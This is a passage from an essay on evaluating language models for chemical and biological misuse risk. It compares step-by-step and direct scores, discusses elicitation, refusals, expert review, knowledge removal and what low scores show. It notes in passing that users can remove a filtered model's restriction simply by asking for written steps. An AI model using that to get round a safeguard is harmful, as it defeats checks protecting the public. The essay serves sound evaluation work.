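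If a model scores high only when it reasons step by step, the steps may have helped it recover knowledge or guess better. To tell which, the evaluator can ask the same questions without answer options, or show the options without the question and measure how often the model still chooses correctly. If the step-by-step score stays high without the options and the model can state the atomic facts, it is much more likely that the steps helped it recover knowledge.

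The last pattern should be rare with current models, but it can happen if a safeguard acts mainly on written reasoning. A model might answer a short question immediately but decline it after writing that the subject is sensitive. This is one reason to record refusals separately for each condition.

### Which score matters for misuse

One reason to use the step-by-step score is that it comes closer to what someone could get from the model. Developers who judge a filtered model by its direct score alone are testing it under a restriction that users can remove by asking for steps. The direct score is more relevant to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

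One objection is that good elicitation can take skill, time and money that most people don't have. This objection is weak when the prompt simply asks the model to work step by step, which takes a few words and some extra tokens. It is much stronger when experts show the model how to divide the problem, as in the least-to-most prompts for GPT-3 on SCAN, because a novice might not know how to divide a problem in an unfamiliar field.

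Anthropic's own exercises give some support to both sides. In a defensive exercise on protecting crops, the company paired biologists with specialists in using language models. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists. But in another exercise, Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to elicit useful information and found they needed their own expertise to frame the questions well. Anthropic concludes that getting the most scientific help from a model is still difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

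An evaluator can report separate step-by-step scores for a plain request, a prompt with examples, and a prompt that already divides the problem. The plain-request score is the most relevant to a casual user, but reporting it alone would understate the risk from a determined expert, for whom the score with the problem already divided is the most relevant. Reporting only the highest score would overstate what a casual user gets.

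A second objection is that a model's ability to answer questions may not lead to harm. On a dashboard covering more than three years of tests, SecureBio reports that frontier models have outscored human experts. But laboratory work also requires materials, equipment and manual skill, which question tests do not measure. In Anthropic's assessment, Mythos 5.1 exceeded the company's benchmarks on several automated biology tests, but expert reviewers found weak judgement, overconfident plans and few new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists its higher risk threshold concerns. It calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for determining the level of risk.

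Expert reviews are closer to practice but harder to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but objects that it depends heavily on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no outside organisation checked it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only evaluations in use whose results outsiders can interpret clearly, partly because benchmark developers usually publish example questions. Question tests are therefore still useful, although they measure only part of what matters.

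Answering test questions is far removed from causing practical harm, which weakens the case for treating a high step-by-step score as proof of danger. It does much less to justify treating a low score on direct answers as evidence of safety. If a model can't answer the questions even with written steps and generous help, the evaluator has some reason to think it would be of little use for the task. But the evaluator learns little from a model that fails only when it must answer immediately, because a real user could let it write out its steps.

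### What a low score says about inability

A single success can show that a model is able to answer a question, provided luck and memorisation are unlikely, but a failure shows only that it did not answer under the conditions of the test. An evaluator who concludes that the model can't answer is assuming that no reasonable change in those conditions would help. The evidence is against this assumption when models answer directly, because asking the same models to write out their steps has turned many failures into successes.

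Step-by-step tests can still understate a model's ability. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had two to three hours to design biological sequences, while Mythos 5.1 had an allowance of a million tokens. The outside review estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It recommends that Anthropic give the model more computing power or show how the score changes as the allowance grows. If the score is still rising at the largest allowance, it is not an upper limit on the model's ability.

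OpenAI's card describes its scores as a lower bound on potential capabilities, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might raise them. It also describes the scores that count refusals as correct as a conservative upper bound on performance. Both descriptions can be right, because the upper bound covers only what the model might have scored if it had not refused. It doesn't cover questions that the model got wrong but might have answered correctly with more time or better tools.

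The same care applies to research on removing knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that stores knowledge about chosen subjects in separate parts of a network, which a developer can then delete. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as never training on the subject. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, and say they have not measured performance on real tasks. Their results support the claim that the models became worse at predicting text about the subject, but don't establish whether the models could still work out an answer from the remaining facts if allowed to reason in writing.

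A failure also shows less when the test has few questions or attempts. If a model gets none of 60 questions right, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 5%. If each independent attempt at a question had a 5% chance of success, someone who could recognise the right answer would have a 64% chance of getting it within 20 attempts.

A well-supported claim therefore states the test conditions. An evaluator might report that a model answered 4% of 200 composite questions correctly, with up to 50,000 tokens of written reasoning, five attempts per question and no tools. The report might add that the model refused no questions and scored 90% on the open-book version. Together, these results are good evidence that the model lacks the knowledge the questions need. They are weaker evidence of what it could do with a search engine, because the open-book score shows that it can use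 the missing facts once it has them.
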